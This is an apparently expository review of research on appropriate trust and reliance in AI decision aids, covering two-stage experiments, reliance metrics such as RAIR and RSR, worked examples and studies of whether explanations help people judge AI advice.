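# Transparency and appropriate trust in AI: evidence of its effects and the problem of missing ground truth

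## Appropriate trust, transparency and ground truth

Appropriate trust in an AI system is trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. Engineers and psychologists took up the idea in the 1980s, when computer-based decision aids came into use, and it now applies to programs that read scans, assess loan applications or answer questions. The most common way to try to achieve appropriate trust is transparency, which means telling users how a system works, how certain its output is, what the output is based on or where the system fails. To test whether transparency works, researchers usually need a set of verified right answers.

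In a hypothetical case, a radiologist reads a mammogram and decides it looks normal. A diagnostic program then labels the same scan suspicious with 80% confidence and highlights in red the tissue that most influenced its output. The radiologist must now decide whether to call the patient back for a biopsy.

The radiologist's trust is an attitude, the degree to which she believes the program will help her find cancers when she is unsure and the patient has something to lose. Her reliance is what she does, in this case whether she goes along with the program and orders the biopsy. The program's trustworthiness is how well it merits her trust. That depends mostly on how often it is right on scans like this one, but also on whether its makers designed it to serve patients or, say, to sell biopsies. The 80% and the red patch are both forms of transparency, and the red patch is also an explanation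 because it is meant to show the reason for this particular output. The biopsy result is the ground truth, the answer that people accept as correct and that a researcher can use to score both the program and the radiologist.

### What makes trust appropriate

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, provides the standard definition of trust in this field. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of actually being exposed to someone else's conduct. Lee and See distinguished these using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In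 this framework, trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour.

Separating trust from reliance matters because reliance has causes besides trust. An operator may trust an automated controller but not have time to switch it on. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite case, in which a customer distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Measurements roughly support this. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations. The ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

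The idea of appropriate trust goes back to Bonnie Muir, who in 1987 proposed a model of how people's trust in decision aids could become calibrated. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, restate her ideal as trust that corresponds exactly with a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Lee and See plotted the user's trust against the automation's capability. The two match on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, express the same idea as an equation between the user's belief about a system's trustworthiness and its actual trustworthiness. They add that the two can match without good evidence, as when a user trusts a website because it looks polished and it happens to be trustworthy.

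Trust that matches a system's average performance can still be wrong for particular cases. Suppose the mammogram program catches 95% of cancers in fatty breast tissue and 60% in dense tissue, and the radiologist trusts it equally on both, at a level that fits its overall record. Her trust is about right for the program as a whole but too high for every patient with dense tissue. Lee and See have two further terms for this kind of failure. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system in general. The radiologist's trust has low specificity, so she would make mistakes on dense tissue that no one could predict from her overall level of trust.

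Lee and See open with accidents that show why more trust is not always better. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust also causes problems, though less dramatic ones. Some operators in paper mills rejected their automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Human-factors researchers call the first failure misuse and the second disuse.

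Schemmer and colleagues add two reasons that apply to AI advice in particular. First, the adviser may not serve the user's interests. A financial adviser who earns a bonus on certain products wants clients to accept the advice and has no reason to help them tell good advice from bad. A user with such an adviser needs less trust, however skilled the adviser is. Second, someone who accepts every recommendation can never do better than the AI alone, because they never use what they know and the AI missed. For a human and an AI together to outperform either one alone, the human has to reject some of the AI's advice and choose correctly which advice to reject.

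### Forms of transparency

Explanations give a reason for a single output, for instance by highlighting the words or pixels that influenced it most or by showing similar past cases. Confidence scores indicate how sure the system is, and they are calibrated if outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Sources identify the documents or data behind an answer so that the user can check them. Disclosed limits show the user where the system fails, for example through a stated error rate or a tutorial on the system's mistakes.

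These can affect trust at different levels. A stated overall accuracy might correct the radiologist's general opinion of the program without helping her tell which of today's scans it got wrong. An experiment therefore has to look at individual cases.

### The two-stage experiment

If the radiologist agrees with the program, she may have followed its advice, or she may have already held the same view. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what she would have answered alone. Schemmer and colleagues borrow a design from research on human advice called the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" only recommends. The participant looks at a case and commits to an answer. The AI's advice then appears, with or without an explanation, and the participant can keep or change the answer. After many cases, the researcher compares the participants who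 saw explanations with those who did not.

The design has become nearly standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, 20 of which used a procedure with two or more steps. Four used a concurrent procedure, with the advice on screen from the start, so at least two must have used both.

In two-stage experiments, people commit to an answer before they see the advice, and this changes how they treat it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues that used this step as one of three ways to reduce over-reliance. A clinic that shows the program's verdict together with the scan omits this step. Two-stage experiments may therefore understate how often people follow wrong advice in ordinary use, though by how much is hard to say.

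The user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of naming them.

| User's first answer | AI's advice | User's final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
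| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
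| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, in which only the advice and the final answer matter. Under this view, following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, whatever the user thought beforehand. Another ten adopt the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two take the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which concerns how far the technology pushes people towards better or worse decisions. The labels conflict, so a user who drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one has shown "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on the paper.

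The traditional and appropriateness views disagree about the top row of the table, where the user and the AI were both wrong and the user stayed wrong. On the traditional view, this is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues object that the AI did not change the user's mind, and that a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of an AI's advice differs ethically from one who would have missed the cancer anyway. They exclude all four outcomes in which the user and the AI initially agree because, they argue, nobody can observe whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the same warning about such cases.

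This seems right as a matter of measurement, but measures that start from disagreement miss the harm that can occur when a person and an AI agree. A radiologist who misses a tumour, sees that the program missed it too, and stops looking, for example, has arguably relied on the program in a harmful way. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

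### The measures

The simplest measures describe only what the user did. Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changed to the AI's answer. Over-reliance (following wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting correct output) also depend on whether the AI was correct.

Schemmer and colleagues replaced the last two with a pair of ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). In the form that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces, they come to this:

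- RAIR = cases in which the user switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI right
- RSR = cases in which the user kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the user was first right and the AI wrong

A perfect user scores 1 on both RAIR and RSR. A user who always follows the AI gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never does gets the reverse. If a user settles every disagreement by tossing a coin weighted to pick the AI's answer 70% of the time, RAIR will be about 0.70 and RSR about 0.30. The two scores add up to about 1 for any such user, however biased the coin.

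A natural measure of discrimination is how much more often a user follows right output than wrong output. Among initial disagreements in a task with two possible answers, the user follows right output at a rate of RAIR and wrong output at a rate of 1 − RSR, so the difference is RAIR + RSR − 1. It is zero for the coin-tosser, the person who always follows and the person who never does, as it should be, because none of them is judging the advice.

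Measures of over-reliance use different denominators. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as a share of all initial disagreements, while 1 − RSR is a share of only those in which the user was right and the AI wrong. The same eight mistakes can therefore give a rate of 13% on the first measure and 40% on the second.

Researchers can compute agreement and switching from the record of people's answers alone, but for every other measure, someone has to establish which answers were right.

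### A worked example

In a hypothetical task with two possible answers, users and the AI initially disagree in 60 cases. The AI is right in 40 and the user in 20. Without explanations, users follow the AI in 24 of the 40 cases where it is right and in 8 of the 20 where it is wrong. With explanations and everything else unchanged, they follow it in 32 of the 40 and in 12 of the 20.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Needs ground truth? |
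|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 32/60 = 0.53 | 44/60 = 0.73 | no |
| Over-reliance, as a share of all disagreements | 8/60 = 0.13 | 12/60 = 0.20 | yes |
| Under-reliance, as a share of all disagreements | 16/60 = 0.27 | 8/60 = 0.13 | yes |
| RAIR | 24/40 = 0.60 | 32/40 = 0.80 | yes |
| RSR | 12/20 = 0.60 | 8/20 = 0.40 | yes |
| Discrimination | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | yes |
| Right final answers | 24 + 12 = 36 | 32 + 8 = 40 | yes |

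(Within these 60 cases agreement is the same number as switching, because users and the AI start out on opposite sides every time.)

The explanations raised the number of right final answers from 36 to 40, so a paper could truthfully report that they improved decisions, but they did not improve discrimination. Users became 20 percentage points more willing to follow the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. They got more answers right only because the AI happened to be right in two out of three disagreements, so following it more often helped more than it hurt. They would also have got 40 right if they had ignored the explanations and always accepted the AI's answer.

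If the numbers were swapped, so that the AI was right in 20 of the disagreements and the user in 40, and users behaved exactly as before, right answers would instead fall from 36 to 32. The explanations have the same effect on people in both versions, but whether right answers rise or fall depends on which AI the experimenter used.

Discrimination is unchanged when measured as a difference between percentages, but it improves slightly when measured with odds, as in the logistic models many experimenters use. Without explanations, the odds of following the AI are 2.25 times as high when it is right as when it is wrong, and explanations raise this ratio to 2.67. With 60 disagreements in each condition, the improvement is far too small to tell from chance.

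Real experiments have produced similar but less clear patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with a RAIR 0.3% to 32.9% higher than explanations based on features alone, and an RSR 1.0% to 24.6% lower than no explanation. The two comparisons have different baselines and the intervals are very wide, so the results support the direction of the trade-off but provide little evidence of its size.

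In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the explanations' effect on whether people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement in that ability.

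Whether the users in the worked example did anything wrong by following the AI more depends on what "appropriate" means. He and colleagues say people should rely on an AI when it is accurate or, "perhaps more precisely", when it is more accurate than they are. On the first reading, whether reliance is appropriate depends on how each case turned out, and on the second, it depends on what the user could reasonably expect. Schemmer and colleagues concede that the two differ. If an AI's errors have no pattern that a person could learn to spot, the best policy is to always follow it when it is better than the person on average and never when it is worse. On the first reading, a user who follows a better AI for this reason still over-relies every time it is wrong. RAIR and RSR make most sense where at least some of the errors have a pattern.

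Another response is to stop counting how often people accept the AI's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by Guo and colleagues, instead values reliance by the payoff from people's decisions. This is useful in medicine, where a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary biopsy but a count of right answers treats the two alike. When they re-analysed three earlier experiments, they also found a design poorly suited to studying whether a human and an AI can outperform either alone, because the AI was consistently better than the human. With an AI like that, participants who follow its advice more often will nearly always score better, whether or not they have understood anything.

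Payoffs still depend on the right answer, which is not always available. If the radiologist sends the patient home, no biopsy is done to check that decision, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Without ground truth, a researcher could fill in only the first row of the worked example's table, which shows that users switched to the AI's answer 32 times without explanations and 44 times with them. Even if the researcher knew that the AI was right in 40 of the 60 cases, but not which 40, those 44 switches would be compatible with anywhere from 24 to 56 right final answers, and with a discrimination anywhere between −0.40 and 0.80.

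## Theory of when transparency can improve trust

Information shown beside an AI's output can help a user tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it tends to look different in the two cases and the user can see the difference. Suppose the red patch on the mammogram usually falls on a suspicious mass when the program is right and on healthy tissue when it is wrong. A radiologist who knows what a mass looks like can use the patch's location to help judge whether the program is right. If the patch looks equally convincing in both cases, it doesn't help her do this.

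### How much a difference is worth

Take an AI that is right 80% of the time and a user who is right 70% of the time alone, and assume that the user does equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. The AI's explanations look sound to the user in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and in 60% of those where it is wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, this gives:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Share in which the AI is right |
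|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks sound | 720 | 120 | 86% |
| Explanation looks unsound | 80 | 80 | 50% |

A user who follows the AI's advice only when it looks sound gets 720 answers right by following it. In the 160 cases where the advice does not look sound, the user's own answers are right 70% of the time, which adds 112. The total is 832 out of 1,000, or 83.2%, which is better than either the user or the AI alone.

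Now suppose the explanations look sound 90% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong. The AI is then right 80% of the time however its explanation looks, so the explanation doesn't help the user judge when to follow it. The user does best by always following the AI, which scores 80%. A user who still rejects advice when the explanation looks unsound scores 79%.

A small difference may not help either. If explanations look sound in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and 85% of those where it is wrong, the AI is still right in 73% of the cases where they look unsound. That beats the user's 70%, so the user would do best to ignore the explanations, even though they carry some information. With the 90% figure unchanged, the 85% would have to fall below about 83% before acting on the explanations improved this pair's score. If the user could tell perfectly when the AI was wrong, the score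 would be 94%.

### Letting the user check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. The AI's answer is that a route to the exit exists, and its explanation is a line drawn along the route. Without the line, the user would have to solve the maze to check the answer, so they can only accept it blindly or disregard it. They can check the line just by seeing whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is quick.

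When people can easily check an AI's answers, even an inaccurate AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who scores 80% alone would score 82% with this AI, and someone who scores 50% alone would score 55%.

Most explanations in experiments are harder to check. An AI might label a film review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Highlighting works well when the question is where Einstein was born, because a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia saying he was born in Ulm settles it. Fok and Weld also think it matters little, for a single decision, whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer. A line through the maze would be just as easy to check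 if a different program had drawn it afterwards.

An explanation can help people verify an AI's answer even if it is incomplete. A line that covers 90% of a maze's route would still save effort, and the effort of checking is central to the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. An explanation can also let people confirm an answer without letting them rule it out, since a line that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no route.

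To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification, and the human and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification and the pair did outperform. In the remaining three, the pair outperformed without verifiable explanations, but so did pairs given only the AI's advice and confidence. All 29 results fit the argument, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after their results were published, and verifiability is a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgment.

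Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the claim that explanations must be verifiable to help. An explanation can be statistically related to the right answer without revealing it, and it can also prompt people to make better use of what they already know. The numbers above support this view, since an explanation that looks sound in 90% of right cases and 60% of wrong ones does not verify the answer but still raises the pair's accuracy to 83.2%. Fok and Weld could reply that this is weak verification, but their claim would then be hard to distinguish from the information condition. Verification is better seen as the strongest way to meet that condition.

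Fok and Weld offer a sharper prediction about a task in which people must find the nearest of a maze's three exits. They conjecture that showing a line to the AI's chosen exit will not help the human and AI together outperform both the human alone and the AI alone, because the user would still have to work out the other two routes. They expect that showing the shortest route to each of the three exits will help. An experiment could disprove either part of this prediction.

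### Knowing where the system fails, and how sure it is

Users can also learn which kinds of cases an AI gets wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but fails in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Similarly, a user who learns that a program rarely raises false alarms might accept its positive results and scrutinise only the negative ones.

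The user doesn't need to see this information beside the output. The photographer can already see the snow and only needs to know how it affects the camera. A general statement about a system can therefore help with individual cases, even though it is the same for all of them, as long as it helps people use differences they can already see. If transparency works this way, lessons about an AI's mistakes should improve discrimination when the mistakes cluster in recognisable cases, but not when they are scattered at random.

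The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that qualified experts take over much of the checking from users. The experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify its performance. A certificate would help users with individual cases only if it also described where the system fails.

Calibrated confidence is a more direct route, but calibration alone is not enough. An AI that attaches "80%" to every output and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user tell cases apart. Some scores also have to be above the user's own chance of being right, and others below it. In the example above, the AI could replace its explanations with a score of 86% on 840 cases and 50% on the other 160. A user who knew that their own answers were right 70% of the time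 would again reach 83.2%. If the scores were 82% and 78%, the same user should follow the AI every time, so the scores would make no difference. The user also has to know their own accuracy, which is difficult.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

An explanation may also raise trust just by being present, if people take it as a sign that the system is competent. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) discusses the common assumption that explanations increase trust, which Kastner and colleagues call the "explainability-trust hypothesis". The paper points out that explanations can be used to mark both right and wrong predictions, and that researchers who hope to increase trust tend to neglect their use in marking wrong ones.

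If explanations raise trust merely by being present, meaningless explanations should raise it about as much as real ones, and both should increase acceptance of right and wrong advice alike. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's reanalysis of an experiment by Lai and Tan partly tests this. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive with the help of an AI's label. Adding a heatmap of the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). A heatmap that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Participants also accepted the AI's labels more often with the random heatmap than with the label alone. The AI was consistently more accurate than the participants, so following it more often could account for much of the gain. The real heatmap may have helped more than the random one, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure.

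Visser and colleagues suggest treating distrust as an attitude separate from trust, to curb over-reliance without causing under-reliance. A person can then have high trust and high distrust at once, using a system while watching for its mistakes. They acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested this idea.

### Comparing users with an ideal decision-maker

Users can lose points by following an AI too much or too little overall, or by following it on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these losses by comparing users with an ideal decision-maker. This imaginary person has the same information as the user, knows exactly how that information relates to the right answers, and chooses between the user's first answer and the AI's to get the highest expected payoff.

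In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the explanation looks sound 90% of the time when the AI is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. We now assume that the task has two possible answers, each right answer earns one point, and the look of the explanation is the only clue. The user and the AI disagree in 380 cases. The explanation looks sound in 300 of these, and the AI is right in 216 of them. It looks unsound in the other 80, and the AI is right in 24. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the 300 cases and the user in the 80, and scores 832, which is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always or never following the AI, whichever is higher, and here it is 800. Good judgment about individual cases can therefore add at most 32 points.

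The researcher then calculates what the ideal decision-maker would score if they had to follow the AI as often as the real user did. The reliance loss is the drop from the benchmark to this score, and the discrimination loss is the further drop to the user's actual score.

| What the user does in the 380 disagreements | User's score | Ideal score at the same rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
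|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 800 | 800 | 32 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in 340, picked at random | 789 | 816 | 16 | 27 |
| Follows the AI in 300, picked at random | 779 | 832 | 0 | 53 |

(The framework expresses both losses as fractions of the 32 available points.)

A user who always follows the AI without evaluating its advice has no discrimination loss, because accepting everything leaves no cases to choose between. A low discrimination loss therefore doesn't show that people evaluated the advice well.

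The distinction changes how to interpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not detectably improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would hardly have helped.

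In Lai and Tan's experiment, heatmaps and a statement of the AI's accuracy led to similar reliance losses, but the discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement. This is surprising, since the stated accuracy was the same for every review. Perhaps knowing it helped people decide when their own view was strong enough to override the AI. In a third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

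The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text. If each text appears only once in the data, the ideal decision-maker appears to know every answer, which makes real users look worse than they are. The main reanalyses used this inflated benchmark. A check that grouped similar cases supported the same conclusions, but the exact size of the losses remains uncertain.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman extend the approach to the value of explanations. They prove that an ideal decision-maker who sees everything the AI saw gains nothing from an explanation that a program derives from the AI's input and prediction. If such an explanation helps real people, it must be because they fall short of this ideal. They may miss information that the explanation makes easier to extract, or they may hold the right beliefs and still choose badly. The proof doesn't cover explanations that bring in outside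 material, such as a document the user has never seen.

They recommend measuring the most anyone could gain from the information in a case, how much of that gain people already capture without explanations, and how much explanations add. When they reanalysed an experiment on judging the sentiment of product reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing that people weren't already using, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. When the task was to spot deceptive hotel reviews, people without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available gain, and explanations helped.

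Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their calculation would have predicted the failure on product reviews, but they did it after the results were known. Publishing the calculation before the experiment would make for a stronger test. If discrimination then clearly rose where the calculation had found no unused information, that would count against the approach. A rise in accuracy alone would not be enough, because the random heatmaps also raised accuracy.

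### From cues to perceived trustworthiness

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adapts psychological theories of how people judge each other's personalities to describe how they form a view of an AI system. People cannot observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness or colourful clothes. Users likewise infer a system's actual trustworthiness from cues such as its past outputs, its stated accuracy and its explanations, and the result is its perceived trustworthiness.

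How well perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness depends on four things:

- relevance: how closely the cue is related to actual trustworthiness
- availability: whether the user has access to the cue
- detection: whether the user notices it
- utilisation: whether the user interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight

The red patch is relevant if its position differs between right and wrong outputs, but it will not help a radiologist who overlooks it or doesn't know how to read it. The information condition requires both that the information is relevant and that the user can detect and use the difference.

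People also base their trust on irrelevant cues, such as a human-like manner or a polished interface, which a designer can give any system however badly it performs. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, warn designers about prominent cues that shape trust without reflecting trustworthiness. The mere presence of an explanation is such a cue when good and bad systems can both produce one. Certificates and colleagues' opinions are cues too, but they reflect the standards of whoever gave them.

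Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness relative to the user's standards. A novice might reasonably find a diagnostic system with 85% accuracy trustworthy, while an expert who is more accurate than the system might require 95%. They also separate accurate judgments from justified ones. If a normally reliable system fails and no available cue reveals the problem, a user who trusts it has made an inaccurate but justified judgment. The remedy is to provide a better cue, since the user did nothing wrong.

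The model predicts that people cannot reliably form an accurate judgment of a system from irrelevant cues alone, and that a relevant cue will help only those who notice it and interpret it correctly. But researchers can always explain away a failed experiment by supposing that participants missed the cue or gave it the wrong weight. A fair test would have to measure noticing and interpretation separately, for instance by using eye tracking to check whether people looked at the cue. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues applied the model to medical agents built on language models and found that people's assessments varied with their standards, their naive theories and how they found and used cues. This is consistent with the model, but so many sources of variation could account for almost any pattern of trust.

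## Experiments on explanations of single predictions

In early experiments, people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation usually made better decisions than people working alone. These results couldn't show whether explanations help people judge the AI's advice, because the AI was so accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) re-examined eight such results and found that the AI would have done better without the person. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75% and the AI alone 87%. The AI's lead was smaller in an income-prediction task by Zhang and colleagues, where people with the AI scored 73% and the AI alone 75%.

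### Experiments that found no benefit

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Crowd workers labelled 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, unassisted workers scored 85% to 87% on the reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

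One group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the others also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. For the LSAT, the researchers found no program that could produce a reasonable explanation, so they used arguments of a sentence or two that they adapted from an exam guide or wrote themselves.

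On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. In all three tasks, people who saw explanations were not detectably more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the net change was small.

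Explanations may have had little to add beyond the confidence score. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who followed the AI on the first group and used their own judgment on the second, with 82% accuracy, would score 89% overall, the same as participants who saw confidence scores.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they noticed the obvious errors and became warier. In a sample of participants' descriptions, 30% of those working on book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those working on the LSAT.

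The same descriptions may explain why highlighting did so little to expose mistakes. Of the 409 that the researchers sorted by hand, 29 mentioned using the explanation to read faster and only 17 using it to check the AI's reasoning. Someone who skims from one highlighted phrase to the next can easily miss a final sentence that reverses the verdict.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not detectably improve. Accuracy also did not detectably improve when one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, although more participants called those explanations useful (53% against 38% on beer reviews).

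Highlighted words reveal little about how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see the whole calculation. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some saw how the formula worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predicted price. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices.

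In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the workings of the two-fact formula were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact formula. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because on ordinary apartments the formula was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it much too high because it added the same amount for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see how the formula worked corrected this price less than participants who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and apartment prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

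The researchers invented this apartment, though, so it had no true price. They judged the prediction too high based on how the formula worked, and people who estimated the price without any formula also gave lower figures. A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms provides firmer evidence. In both experiments, people who saw how the formula worked made larger errors when estimating this apartment's price than people who didn't, although the researchers did not detect a difference in how closely the two groups followed the formula.

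In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a formula, and seeing its workings no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, seeing the workings again made them worse at this, except among those who read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, since the warning contained no new information about the formula and only drew people's attention to the rooms.

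A pilot for the third experiment also exposed a weakness in the two-stage design. Participants completed both stages for one apartment before moving on to the next. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact formula gave first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned to apply the formula themselves. Their first estimates therefore didn't show what they would have said without the AI. The main experiment avoided the problem by collecting every first estimate before introducing the formula.

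Other kinds of explanation might have done better. In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), Wang and Yin compared four: how much each feature matters to the model in general, how much each feature pushed this particular prediction up or down, similar past cases, and the change that would have reversed the prediction. They tested whether each kind improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and brought their trust closer to its accuracy. Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, which they felt they knew something about, and what kind of trees covered a patch of land, which they felt they knew little about.

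On the reoffending task, explanations that showed how each feature contributed to the prediction met more of the three aims than the other kinds did. Explanations that showed what would have reversed the prediction did not appear to improve the match between trust and accuracy, although people often explain their own decisions that way. On the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the aims.

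All these experiments used classifiers and formulas much weaker than current systems, so their accuracy figures are dated. People's tendency to skim highlights or overlook details such as a third bathroom may have changed less.

### Experiments that found a benefit

People may sensibly skip checking an explanation if it takes as much effort as solving the problem themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard enough that checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze unaided. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake.

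These results support Fok and Weld's argument about mazes and suggest that some of the earlier failures happened because explanations saved people too little work. But mazes are an unusually favourable task.

Another approach is to make people think for themselves before they accept the AI's advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut its carbohydrates while keeping its flavour. Some saw the AI's suggestion with a simple explanation. Others had to make a decision first, wait for the suggestion or click to request it. Together, these three designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more from the three designs than people who don't. A company that chose the design its users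 trusted and liked most would probably have rejected the ones that reduced over-reliance most.

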